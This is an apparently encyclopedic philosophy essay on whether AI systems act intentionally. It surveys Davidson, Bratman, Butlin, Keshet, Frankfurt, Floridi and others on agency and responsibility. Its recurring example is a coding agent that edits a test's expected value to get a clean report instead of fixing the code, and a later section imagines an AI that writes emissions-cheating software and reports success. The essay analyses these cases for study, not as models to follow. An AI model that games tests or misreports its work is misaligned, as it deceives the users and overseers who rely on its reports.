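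Dung reports Butlin as arguing that a model-based learner acts for a reason because it represents a fact that counts in favour of its action, and acts on that fact. If its goal is a clean report, for example, the fact that changing the test leads to one counts in favour of changing it. This closely matches Davidson's primary reason, since the values of the states correspond to the favourable attitude and the table of what follows from what corresponds to the belief. We could even solve Larry's problem for such a system by altering one entry at a time and seeing which alteration changes the choice. In the model-free learner, the 10 results from earlier successes and contains nothing about a clean report, so it's hard to say what consideration the learner acts on.

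*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) disputes this contrast, arguing that model-free learners can also have intent, even though people usually associate intent with planning and an understanding of causes. "System 1" is psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking. Human habits give this view some support, since a driver who brakes at a red light without thinking still brakes intentionally. But the driver can usually say what braking is for, while a model-free learner's stored number doesn't show what its action is for.

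Butlin counts model-free learners as agents too, though in a more basic sense than acting for reasons. This kind of agency requires a history of learning in which the system came to produce outputs because of what they led to. This puts him at odds with the interpretivists. Suppose engineers record what a trained learner does in every state, then train a second system to copy it by showing it the correct output for each input. The two behave alike, so an interpretivist should ascribe the same goals to both. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training didn't depend on what its own outputs led to. For the same reason, he denies that a language model trained only to predict the next word is an agent.

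Further training can change that. A coding agent would have the right kind of history if its developer had rewarded it for the results of whole sequences of commands. To meet the condition for acting for reasons, it would also have to predict the results of its commands, evaluate them and choose accordingly. Butlin thinks that language models are well suited to learning to make these predictions. He calls this a crucial step on one route to agency, but not enough for agency.

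Bratman's theory is a problem for this reply because R-Max doesn't keep a plan. It takes one step and then calculates again from its new state, so it has something like beliefs and desires but nothing that settles a question and keeps it settled. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, uses reinforcement learning to argue against Bratman. It defines planning as the simulation of future decisions with a model of the environment. On that definition, people weigh ends and means in a single calculation rather than first forming an intention and then looking for means.

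The evidence comes from tasks in which a person's first choice affects which options they are likely to get next. People's first choices shift when those probabilities or the later rewards change, as we would expect if they simulate both stages. This is good evidence that people look ahead, but weaker evidence against intentions. Someone can compare dentists, then settle on one and stop comparing, but a task whose rewards keep changing gives people little reason to settle on an option. Defenders of machine intention therefore have to choose which account of intention a machine should meet. The early Davidson, who required only a desire and a belief, could accept that R-Max acts intentionally. Bratman could more easily accept that the belief-desire-intention program does.

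### Whether the reasons belong to the system

Dung accepts that model-based learners do what Butlin describes, but calls it goal-directed control and denies that it amounts to acting for reasons. His own account rates agency on five dimensions and treats the two as separate dimensions. He worries that Butlin's condition is too broad. Your brain selects movements using representations that you can neither reflect on nor experience. If calculating outcomes were enough, behaviour driven by these representations might count as intentional action, even though the representations are not your reasons for anything.

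Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons as reasons, and then endorse or revise them. He takes his conditions for belief from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. The system's information must be separate enough from its motivation to combine with different goals. The information must also have some internal structure, typically with elements for objects or properties, and change with new evidence. R-Max does well on separation, because it keeps its two tables apart, but badly on structure, because each row stands for a whole situation. Dung thinks it conceivable that some current or near-future model-based systems have beliefs in this sense, but reflecting on reasons is a much harder condition to meet.

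Requiring intentional agents to recognise reasons as such may set the standard too high. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) compares a cat with a child. The cat is stalking a pigeon when she notices a large dog, feels afraid and retreats, without judging that the dog is a reason to retreat. The child reaches for an apple, realises that it belongs to her friend and decides that taking it would be wrong. O'Brien argues that both can be intentional agents, and that the capacity to recognise reasons as such could define a subcategory of these agents.

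People also act on purpose without reflecting on their reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes someone who runs for the last bus and misses it by a wide margin. The runner may have had no view on whether they were trying to reach the bus before it left or to get the driver to see them and wait, but they were certainly running on purpose. Butterfill reserves "acting for reasons" for actions that awareness of the reasons helps to cause, which is close to Dung's usage, but still treats the runner's action as purposive. Dung offers his conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary, so his objection doesn't establish that a model-based learner fails to act intentionally.

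The example of the brain's movement system is harder to answer. A defender of Butlin can say that the movement system's calculations aren't your reasons because you are a larger system with reasons of your own, whereas R-Max isn't part of anything larger. That difference breaks the analogy, but it doesn't show that R-Max has the point of view that acting for a reason requires, one from which a fact could count in favour of anything. A coding agent comes closer to Dung's standard, since it can write down a reason, criticise it and change course, but experiments are needed to establish whether the reason it writes down is the one that caused its action.

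Another objection is that the learner's values are not its own. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, considers a learner whose designer rewards it more for cheese than for grapes. It can end up with grapes by accident or through ignorance, but it can't knowingly and competently choose them over cheese, and it can't change its reward scheme by learning. O'Brien suggests that an intentional agent needs some independence from desires that a designer or its biology has given it, and Sripada's learner seems to have very little. However, Sripada thinks it plausible that people are also reinforcement learners, with rewards fixed by biology. If they are, a strict demand for independence would exclude people too. Sripada concludes that neither people nor machines would then be truly responsible for what they did, which is compatible with Butlin's claim that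 such learners act for reasons.

### What the right way would be in a machine

Davidson describes a climber whose belief and desire unnerve him so much that he loosens his grip. The example shows that a belief and a desire can cause behaviour in the wrong way for it to count as intentional. The same can happen in a machine. A coding agent might represent deleting the tests as a way to get a clean report, and give a clean report a high value. If working through the consequences uses up the computer's memory, the program could crash and wipe the test files. The deletion would be an accident, even though the agent's belief and desire caused it.

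For a belief-desire-intention program, an engineer can say what went wrong. A command is intentional if the program issued it because it was the next step of a plan it had adopted, and the crash bypassed the plan. In R-Max, an output is intentional if the system produced it because the comparison of values put it first. Some philosophers also require the mental states to keep guiding the movement, and we can test for that too. The crash would have wiped the files even if an empty test folder had counted as a failure. An investigator can check this by changing that one fact and running the program again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a climber.

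It is harder to say why those routes are the right ones. If they are right because the designers meant the program to work that way, then the machine's intentions depend on the designers', as with Davidson's missile, whose apparent desire belonged to the people who built it. Butlin's appeal to history could avoid this dependence. Training preserves the connections that have the right effects, so we could call a route right if the system learned to use it because of its results. The crash has no such history. But if crashes had repeatedly earned a reward in training, the agent might have learned to cause them, and wiping the files would then be its method. This seems correct, since a climber could also learn to loosen his grip by frightening himself.

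The proposal is easiest to apply to systems with separate tables and plans. A large neural network has no labelled place where it compares values, so researchers would have to find the route before asking whether training had selected it.

O'Brien raises a deeper doubt with an imaginary computer. Its designer gave it a desire-like state, and in certain circumstances there is an 80 per cent chance that the computer suppresses that state and a 20 per cent chance that it acts on it. The designer doesn't directly determine which happens, but it isn't clear that the computer controls anything either, since it may only be a place where causes operate. Philosophers have long made the same complaint, known as the problem of the disappearing agent, about the standard theory of human action. If mental events cause bodily events, the person seems to have no role. Defenders of the theory answer that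 the mental events are the person's own thoughts, and that these guide the movement as it unfolds. Anyone who accepts this answer for people but rejects it for machines needs to explain what makes thoughts a person's own.

### Corporations as a precedent

Some philosophers already attribute intentional agency to some things that people make. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), count a system as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would have things be, and the capacity to act on both together. They introduce the idea with a small robot that finds cylinders lying on their sides and sets them upright. They argue that a well-organised corporation meets the same conditions.

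List and Pettit use a puzzle about voting to answer the objection that a corporation's beliefs are only a summary of its members' beliefs. Suppose three directors agree to launch a product if, and only if, it is both safe and affordable. Ann thinks it is both, Bob thinks it is safe but too expensive, and Carol thinks it is affordable but unsafe. A majority votes that the product is safe and a majority votes that it is affordable, but two of the three directors oppose the launch. If the board reasons from its votes on safety and cost, as a consistent body might, it will decide to launch. The intention to launch then belongs to the board, although most of the directors think the product fails the test they agreed on.

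List argued in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that corporations and some AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents, and that if we accept corporations as agents, we have less reason to resist accepting those AI systems too. He distinguished intentional agency from moral agency, which also requires the capacity to make and act on moral judgements, and thought that a machine could have intentional agency without moral agency.

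The precedent helps the reply by showing that someone can keep the ordinary account of intention and still ascribe an intention to a thing that has no body or brain of its own. But when the board launches its product, Ann, Bob and Carol vote on purpose, and somebody signs the order on purpose. A defender of the standard conception can therefore point to a human intention at every step of a corporate action, even where no human being intended the whole. In the edited test, by contrast, the nearest human intention is the user's intention in typing the request.

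## The reply that people act and machines do not

A defender of the intention-based theory can reply that it is sufficient because artificial agents do not act at all. On this view, people act and use software to do so, so the theory needs only the user's intention in typing the request, not an agent inside the machine. The defender has to argue that the coding agent did not edit the test in the sense in which a person turns on a light, and also that the edit can still be something a person did. If nobody did it, the edit would be an event that no one performed, like a change in the weather, and few users who found it in their project would accept that.

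### Original and derived intentionality

People who deny that software acts usually rely on John Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality. Keshet (2026) illustrates it in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. When someone thinks there is a dog in the yard, the thought is about the dog whether or not anyone interprets it, and if there is no dog, the person is mistaken. The thought has original intentionality, which Keshet calls "intrinsic". A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people built the thermometer and know how to read it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. The reading has derived intentionality, as marks on paper do.

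Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough to produce original intentionality. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and get back sensible answers, yet the man understands neither. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules would understand no more than the man does.

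This matters for action because an intention has to be about something. A coding agent may write "change the expected value to 11" before it edits a test. If those words are about the test only in the way that a shopping list is about milk, they are no more an intention than the list is. If the same is true of everything in the software, the software has no intentions.

### Keshet's argument

Keshet applies the distinction to transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. His argument runs as follows:

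- Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself.
- An agent can commit itself only if it has original intentionality and can regard its actions as its own.
- Agency of this kind is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
- Transformer-based systems lack original intentionality and cannot regard actions as their own.
- They are therefore not proper subjects of moral responsibility.

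Keshet supports the claim about responsibility by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame the deceiver because the deception expresses a commitment, however bad. He explains commitment using the example of a promise. A person who intends to keep a promise can later recognise whether they kept it, and can stand by it or disown it. A system with only derived intentionality may behave as if it had made a commitment, but it has no point of view from which to make one.

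The conclusion follows without the claim about free will. Keshet needs that claim to answer someone who thinks that a model chooses freely because it can give different outputs to the same request. Models do this because of the way they produce text. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

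*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the coding agent is about to name the file it will change, and only two names are possible. The test file has a score of 2 and the source file a score of 1. With *T* = 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. With *T* = 0.5, they are 88% and 12%. The software then samples a name, which means drawing one at random with these probabilities. The same agent with the same request may therefore edit the test file in one run and the source file in another. Keshet argues that this randomness doesn't make the agent the author of either edit.

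### Sampling, stakes and content

He is right about that, but the argument doesn't depend on sampling. A developer can remove the randomness by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The agent would then name the test file every time, and Keshet would still deny that it chose to. Randomness doesn't rule out action either, since a person who tosses a coin to decide between two restaurants still goes to one intentionally.

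Keshet also does not rely on the idea that a machine has nothing at stake. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that people's moral decisions affect their own lives, which would not be true of a "moral" language model. This difference could support an argument about responsibility, but it would be a poor basis for one about action, because people do plenty of things on purpose with nothing at stake, such as doodling during a phone call.

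The claim that a model's content is derived is much more important to the argument. Keshet defends it by arguing that training teaches a model to predict the next token of human text, whether or not the text is true, and that text connects words only with other words. Stevan Harnad called the difficulty of connecting symbols to things the symbol grounding problem. Keshet thinks models that also process images have only partly overcome it, because they rely too much on text and often describe things that aren't in the picture.

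This account of training leaves out rewards for the results of commands. Through these rewards, a failing test affects the model directly, not only through what people have written about failing tests. Even training on prediction alone can produce more than links between words. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered this representation.

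Freire and colleagues don't think that such results establish understanding. Grindrod argues that a model's words are about things in the world because the model produces them using a mapping from its internal states to the world. Freire and colleagues reply that even if this is correct, the words could be about things in the world without the model having any mental states. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of genuine intentionality in these systems. Keshet makes the stronger claim that the architecture rules it out.

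It is hard to see how the architecture could rule out original intentionality on Keshet's own terms, since he leaves open what it consists in and allows that it may be physical. Describing the network only in terms of probabilities therefore doesn't show that meaning is absent, any more than describing a brain only in terms of cells does. His answer to functionalists, that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it, has a similar weakness. It counts against crediting Block's lookup machine with a mind, but functionalists also look inside the system, so they need not credit the machine with one either.

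### Human habits

Keshet objects that a model selects its next token without deliberating, evaluating alternatives or committing itself. But if an action requires all this, locking the front door out of habit on the way to work isn't an action. Someone who does it doesn't deliberate or compare it with leaving the door open, and may not remember it a minute later.

Keshet's premise about commitment accommodates habits more easily, because it requires only a capacity to regard actions as one's own. The person who locked the door can say "that was me" and apologise to anyone they locked in. But if the capacity is enough, producing one particular edit without deliberating no longer counts against the coding agent. Keshet has to show that it couldn't own or disown any edit. He argues that a model may defend keeping promises in one context and breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile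 the two. But a current model will often try to reconcile them if a user shows it both answers. A better objection to the model is that what it says then may not constrain it in the next conversation.

The argument is also about responsibility, and a defender who wants to show that software doesn't act has to extend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes action in a fairly weak sense from activity in which someone weighs the options, adopts a goal and knowingly pursues it. Keshet's conditions fit the second kind. O'Brien's cat, which retreats from a dog, cannot disown its retreat, yet many philosophers would say that it retreats intentionally. So a system could fail Keshet's conditions and still act in the way a cat does. To rule that out, the defender has to rely on the claim about derived content alone.

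### The accordion effect

If the coding agent doesn't act, the user may still have edited the test. Joel Feinberg named the accordion effect in a 1965 essay that reworked H. L. A. Hart's claim that sentences about actions serve mainly to ascribe responsibility. In his example, Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter's opening the door caused Paul's death, that Peter's startling Paul caused it, or that Peter killed Paul.

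Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, compares two versions of the effect that Michael Bratman had distinguished. Feinberg's version applies only where a suitable verb exists. "Kill" includes the death in the action, but no such verb includes the accident in the action of a driver who causes one by running a red light. Davidson's version has no such condition, because he held that an agent causes what his actions cause. Fockner thinks Feinberg and Davidson were describing the same effect from opposite directions. Feinberg started with "killed" and looked for the causing it contains, whereas later writers started with the causing and worked towards "killed".

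Davidson's version gives the defender a simple account of the edited test. The user's typing caused the edit, so the user edited the test, though unintentionally. Davidson holds that one event can have several descriptions, so the user's editing of the test is just the typing. What happened in the computer afterwards, including what the language model did, was a consequence of that action and not a further action. George quotes Davidson's summary in *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement*: "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature."

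This has the odd result that if the user typed the request at nine and the file changed at ten, the user had finished editing the test an hour before it changed. Davidson knew the puzzle from cases of killing, since a victim may die long after being poisoned. He published one solution in 1969 and replaced it in 1985. Software makes the puzzle more common but no worse. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes personal agents that start up on a schedule, keep a memory between sessions and send messages on the user's behalf. On Davidson's account, when such an agent sends a message tonight, the user's act of sending it may have taken place last week.

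Feinberg's condition about verbs is harder to meet. Causing someone to edit a test is not the same as editing it, just as causing someone to move a finger is not the same as moving their finger. Hart and Tony Honoré held that we do not trace the cause of an event back through another person's fully voluntary act. Feinberg criticised this principle, but it would explain why Jones, who got Smith to shoot Clifford, did not shoot Clifford himself. If software never acts voluntarily, it can't block the accordion effect as Smith does, so the claim that machines don't act supports the claim that the user edited the test.

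However, the accordion effect also applies to other people. The developer intentionally trained the model, and the training also caused the edit. By Davidson's principle, the developer therefore edited the test too, despite never having heard of the project. Davidson could accept this, because several people can cause one event. But a user who wants to know who edited the test will not learn much from a list of everyone whose work contributed.

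### When the system chooses the means

*Acting with AI* contrasts two requests. A user who asks a model to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. An agent told to "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week" may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and book without asking again.

Someone who pushes over the first of a thousand dominoes has knocked down the last one, so the number of steps between a person and a result is not the problem. The push and the layout together settle which dominoes fall. The request for a flight, however, fits many bookings, and the software's processing determines which one it makes. The user's intention explains why there is a booking, but not why it is for six in the morning with two connections.

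The same is true of the edited test. The user would have typed the same words if the agent had repaired the function, so the user's intention can't explain why the agent changed the test instead. The theory can still classify the edit as the user's unintentional action, but the explanation has to come from something in the software, such as a tendency to seek clean reports. A defender can call "seek" a figure of speech, as with Davidson's missile, but here the word doesn't refer to any designer's desire.

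### The Volkswagen case

In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) discuss a larger example of the same kind. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test. The software switched the emission controls on during the test and off on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

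Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish three kinds of agency. The software had causal agency because it made a difference to what happened. The managers and engineers had intentional agency because they acted on intentions. Johnson and Verdicchio describe the whole fraud in terms of triadic agency, which belongs to a user, a designer and an artefact together. The managers count as users because they commissioned the work and set its goals, which were to meet performance targets and pass the test. The engineers allegedly designed the software because they couldn't achieve both. The managers, the engineers and the software all contributed to the fraud, but only the managers and engineers can be responsible, because only they had intentions.

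Johnson and Verdicchio then replace the engineers with an advanced AI that the managers tell to pass the test without making the car more expensive. It writes the same cheating software and reports success. They hold that this AI has only causal agency, so it can be neither malicious nor negligent. They ask instead whether the managers ordered a system that would solve problems legally or not. They also ask whether the engineers who built it ignored an instruction to keep it within the law, or failed to ask if it would be used where the law mattered.

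These are sensible questions about negligence, but there may no longer be any fraud. The engineers in the real case allegedly meant to cheat, but perhaps nobody did in the imagined one, and the accordion effect can't supply the missing intention. People can kill or break things unintentionally, but they can't unintentionally lie or cheat. The managers would have caused the regulators to believe something false, perhaps through carelessness, but no one would have cheated. The same lines of code would then be part of a fraud in one case and an accident in the other. A defender can accept this, but anyone who thinks the AI cheated will see it as a reason to reject the view.

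Johnson and Verdicchio deny that the AI has intentions because they see a fundamental difference between computation and sentient beings, though they admit they have no decisive evidence for it. Their argument for holding only people responsible doesn't depend on that difference. They regard responsibility as a way of motivating people to behave well, so they think it should fall on those who can prevent harm. On that view, blaming software would be pointless if the blame changed nothing, even if the software had intentions.

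### Human goals and the word "agent"

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also holds only people responsible, but she accepts that machines can act in a minimal sense. An AI system can pursue a goal and set its own sub-goals, but the goal itself belongs to the people who designed and approved the system. She contrasts this with animals, whose biology can explain their goals of survival and reproduction.

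Her main example is a program that learns to monitor a patient's mental health. When its information is ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the patient accordingly. Popa argues that the workings of the software cannot fully explain this overestimate, which makes sense because the designers want people to seek help. If the program wrongly classifies a patient as better and the patient relapses, it has failed at what they built it to do. Responsibility for its failures can lie with designers and programmers, and possibly with the clinicians who judged it suitable for the patient.

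The designers' goal does explain the caution in this example. In the case of the edited test, we can tell from the human goal that the edit was a failure, but not why the agent failed in that way. A monitoring program also has one purpose, while a general language model is trained to handle a huge range of requests. A goal broad enough to cover them all, such as being helpful, would fit almost any output and explain very little.

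Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, would reserve the words "agent" and "agency" for human beings. They find Johnson's account of how people and computers work together almost accurate, but object that she uses the same word for people, machines and the combination of the two. They suggest "factor", "cause" or "actor" for the computer's part. They also criticise Floridi for calling some artificial systems moral agents that are accountable but not responsible. They point out that nobody speaks of a moral avalanche or a moral chainsaw, and that we can switch off or reprogram a faulty system without calling it an agent. Peter-Paul Verbeek, drawing partly on actor-network theory, holds that moral agency emerges from people and technology together. They reject this view because it makes responsibility hard to assign to any individual.

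They worry that calling machines agents will excuse people too soon. One of their examples is a program Amazon developed to rate job applicants, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Calling this program a moral agent doesn't help anyone find out who should have checked it. That is a good reason to be careful with the word "agent", though "actor" seems hardly less misleading. Freire and colleagues prefer "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. Neither term settles whether the software has intentions, because that doesn't depend on what we call it.

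### The responsibility gap

Critics say that if machines do not act, no one seems responsible for the harm a machine causes when no person could have foreseen or controlled its behavior. In 2004, Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

Popa reports Matthias's argument that the gap opens in stages. Programmers create a learning system whose code they can't read or check for errors. Its surroundings then come to influence its behaviour more than its initial state does. Programming, training and use become hard to tell apart, and in the end nobody can control each thing the machine does. Matthias holds that we should not blame people for what they could not control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to current agents. The developer can't predict what the agent will do, and neither can the user who prompted it, because it may make errors or follow instructions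 a third party has planted.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds cases in which there is no operator to hold responsible. An agent's owner may die while it keeps running, or hide behind anonymous shell companies. The paper recommends finding ways to hold accountable either the AI itself or a person or organisation associated with it. A hidden owner is a different problem from Matthias's, because the owner may be fully responsible but hard to find. In his cases, there may be nobody at fault even when everyone involved is known.

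Popa replies that the gap appears only if we leave out human goals. She would ask what people meant the machine to achieve and which other norms it should not undermine. She tests this on two of Matthias's examples. If a Mars rover learns its own way of exploring and falls into a hole, the fall defeats the purpose of exploring, so its designers should plan for falls, perhaps with extra sensors or a second machine. If a toy robot learns to race around a flat and injures a child, it may have served its goal of entertaining, but it has violated a safety norm that its designers should have built in.

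The reply works well for the toy, because anyone who builds a moving toy should think about collisions. It is weaker for the rover. Popa admits that designers might not anticipate the first fall, and says that they should consider such cases in later designs. That gives them a duty to improve the rover, but it doesn't make the first fall their fault. So there is still a gap, if the gap means a harm for which nobody was at fault.

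But the gap in responsibility is not evidence that machines act. Calling the rover an agent would fill the gap only if the rover could be responsible, and Floridi denies that his artificial agents are responsible. People can also be made to pay for harm without being at fault, and courts have their own rules for attributing a program's acts to someone.

The gap is also narrower than the argument from unpredictability implies. The owner of a dog that bites can't predict whom it will bite next, but can still be negligent in letting it loose. Likewise, a developer who has seen coding agents edit tests can foresee that kind of harm without knowing whose tests an agent will edit next. Matthias's argument is much stronger for kinds of harm nobody has seen before.

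## Accounts of action that do not require intention

If the coding agent edited the test but had no intentions, some other feature must distinguish the edit from a ball breaking a window. Philosophers have looked for this feature mostly in animals, which often seem to act without plans or reasons. People who study AI have borrowed these answers and added others.

### Guidance

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves with strings. The legs might follow the same pattern and carry the spider to the same place, but only the spider without strings is walking. Frankfurt took this to be the same contrast as between a person raising an arm and the arm merely going up. Since the contrast exists in spiders, he concluded that we can't explain it with concepts that don't apply to them.

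Frankfurt also thought that causal theories are wrong to distinguish actions from mere movements by what happened beforehand. In his example, a man at a party plans to spill his drink as a signal to his fellow robbers, and becomes so nervous that his hand shakes and the drink spills. The case is similar to that of Davidson's climber. For Frankfurt, the spill isn't an action because the man was not guiding his hand at the time.

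Frankfurt calls a movement purposive if it adjusts to make up for interference and whatever caused the interference doesn't also explain the adjustment. Not all purposive movements are actions. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, but a mechanism in the eye controls this, so it isn't something the person does. In an action, the whole creature guides the movement. The creature doesn't have to make any corrections, as long as it is ready to. A driver coasting downhill may never touch the brake because he is happy with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding the car. Frankfurt confusingly calls all movement of this kind "intentional", but he doesn't think that agents intend all their actions.

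The account fits the edited test well. Suppose another program keeps restoring the 12. If the coding agent reruns the tests, finds the failure and tries another way to get a clean report, it is compensating for interference. If nothing interferes and the first edit works, the agent is like the coasting driver. A ball that is about to miss the window doesn't correct its path. So the edit and turning on a light may share a feature that the breaking of the window lacks, and an investigator can look for it without deciding whether the software has beliefs.

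A thermostat also compensates for interference, since it runs the heating for longer when someone opens a window. Whether it acts therefore depends on Frankfurt's other requirement, that the whole system guides the behaviour. This requirement is easy to apply to a spider but hard to apply to a device that is little more than one control mechanism. Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* describes a more precise version by Tyler Burge, who wrote in 2009 that action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, which comes from its central capacities and not purely from a subsystem. Physiologists draw a similar line between flexible behaviour under central control and inflexible reflexes, but Burge extends the idea to some single-celled organisms, which have no nervous system. In a coding agent, the model's choice of the next command would presumably count as central, while a routine that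 shortens long test reports before the model reads them would be more like a reflex.

John Hyman's "Acts and Intentions" extends action to agents with functionally differentiated parts, meaning parts that do different jobs. Unlike a ball, a coding agent has such parts, because the model writes a command, other software carries it out, and a record of the session stores the result. If this is the feature that matters, we could say that the coding agent edited the test, much as we say that a person, and not the person's hand, turned on the light. But a clock has such parts too, so anyone who relies on this feature has to either accept that clocks act or add another condition.

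On Frankfurt's account, the edit could be the user's action if the user watches every command and is ready to stop the agent, because the user is then guiding its work as the driver guides the coasting car. The edit would not be the user's action if the user had gone to lunch. Davidson's version of the accordion effect attributes the edit to the user in both cases, which seems less plausible.

### Minimal agency

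Frankfurt didn't explain in detail what makes something a whole that can guide its own movements. The enactivists Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde tried to do so in "Defining Agency" (2009). They propose three conditions for agency, which exclude a Parkinson's tremor. Individuality requires that an agent's own processes mark it off from its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry requires that the agent be the source of its activity, and normativity requires that it regulate that activity by norms of its own.

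A bacterium that swims towards glucose meets all three conditions. Tomczyk explains its individuality through autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced to describe living things. The bacterium's chemical processes continually rebuild the parts that carry them out, which keeps it distinct from the water around it. It is the source of its movement because it uses its own energy to swim. Reaching the glucose is good for the bacterium whether or not anyone is watching, because it needs food to survive.

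Hurricanes and candle flames also hold together by exchanging energy with their surroundings, but few people would say that they act. Tomczyk cites Howard Pattee's suggestion that action requires selecting between alternatives, whereas a flame's next state simply follows from its last one by physical law. Di Paolo adds that even a system that rebuilds itself isn't an agent unless it can also improve its situation when conditions become unfavourable. A flame can't move out of a draught the way a bacterium can swim away from a harmful chemical.

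According to Tomczyk, existing machines fail these conditions because a designer decides where an artificial system begins and ends. In the case of the coding agent, we could count the model as the agent, or the model together with the software that runs it, or a single session, and nothing in how the software works makes one of these answers correct. The coding agent also has trouble meeting the normativity condition. A bacterium starves if it keeps swimming the wrong way, but a coding agent is no worse off if it leaves a test failing. Its developer may withdraw it later, but that would apply the developer's standard rather than one belonging to the agent.

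A requirement of metabolism would exclude machines, but Tomczyk points out that none of the three conditions mentions being alive. She allows that someone might build a machine that meets them, and expects that it would work the same way as a living organism without being one.

In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) argues that AI systems already meet the conditions. He says they are distinct from their surroundings because their hardware or software sets them apart, and because a program that interacts with an environment has to distinguish itself from it. He counts them as the source of their activity because they use computing resources to change things, and he says they have norms because their programmers gave them a goal, such as reducing errors or increasing a reward. But Longin also says that a system must generate its own norms, and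 a goal set by a programmer doesn't meet that requirement. If the requirement is kept, no software is an agent, and if it is dropped so that his argument works, nearly all software is. Either way, the conditions can't distinguish the coding agent from a script that runs the tests every night.

The minimal agency account does at least distinguish actions from other events. The bacterium regulates its movement by its own norms when it swims towards glucose, but not when a current carries it there. The account is less convincing for people, because turning on a light does little to keep anyone alive. Enactivists can reply that people have other norms, and Barandiaran has argued for a sensorimotor level of autonomy distinct from the biological one. But if habits of movement can give a system norms of its own, it is harder to exclude machines for not feeding themselves.

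### Choosing a level of description

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a more permissive account in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They hold that an agent must be interactive (it and its environment affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus), and adaptable (it can change the rules it follows based on experience).

*A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) applies the three criteria to simple examples. A rock meets none of them. A pendulum is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. A thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous, presumably because it changes state only when the temperature does. A program that screens job applications seems to meet all three, so Floridi can count it as an agent, and even as a moral agent.

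Floridi adds that the criteria apply only at a "level of abstraction", which is a choice of what to observe. A farmer may call a tomato a vegetable and a botanist may call it a fruit, and each is right at their own level. He thinks philosophers who require consciousness, intentionality and free will have chosen a level at which only beings much like adult humans qualify as agents. At a more abstract level, people and programs both respond to new situations and change their behaviour as they learn.

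In the example of the edited test, this choice determines whether the coding agent meets all three criteria, even though the edit itself is the same. If we observe only the commands and files in one session, the agent responds to the tests, keeps going without further instructions, and changes its approach when an edit fails, so it seems to meet all three. If we also observe the numbers inside the model, we see that they stay the same throughout the session. The same fixed rule turns each text into the next one, so the agent isn't adaptable. If we observe those numbers during the months of training, we see them change with experience, so the agent is adaptable again.

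Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri object to Floridi partly because of this dependence on the chosen level. They are concerned with moral agency, but the objection applies to agency of any kind. A defender can answer that the purpose of an inquiry fixes the level, so the choice isn't arbitrary. For example, someone who wants to predict what a coding agent will do to their files has no reason to look at numbers inside the model. This answer works when people agree about the purpose. In the dispute about action, however, one side wants to know whether anything in the software counted in favour of the edit, and they can't find that out at a level that leaves out internal states.

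Floridi replies that intentional states are desirable in an agent but unnecessary, because a theory that requires them assumes a privileged access to other minds that nobody has. But indirect evidence about intentions can be good evidence. We can find out that Larry went to the barber for a haircut by asking him, or by seeing whether he stays when the barber runs out of soda.

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also object that many devices and institutions can take in information and adapt to it without acting in the strict sense. Their example is a hiring or diagnostic system whose decisions have moral consequences although it has no grasp of justice or harm. This is a good objection to calling the system a moral agent, but a weaker one to saying that it acts, because a spider acts without any grasp of justice.

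### Scales and profiles

Many writers have responded to these difficulties by no longer looking for a single boundary. Longin thinks that Davidson's theory excludes every artificial system and that minimal agency includes them all, so neither can account for the apparent difference between a humanoid robot and a program that helps with medical diagnosis. He proposes a scale with minimal agency at the bottom, intentional agency at the top and other sets of conditions in between.

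Longin suggests a "minimal theory of mind" for the middle of the scale. Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly developed this idea to explain how young children and apes keep track of what others believe without understanding belief. A creature with this ability can tell what goal a movement is directed at. It can also register where an object was when someone last encountered it, and expect that person to act as if the object were still there. Longin doubts that many AI systems meet these conditions. Belief-desire-intention programs come close, because they record their relation to the environment and pursue goals, but they don't attribute goals to anything else.

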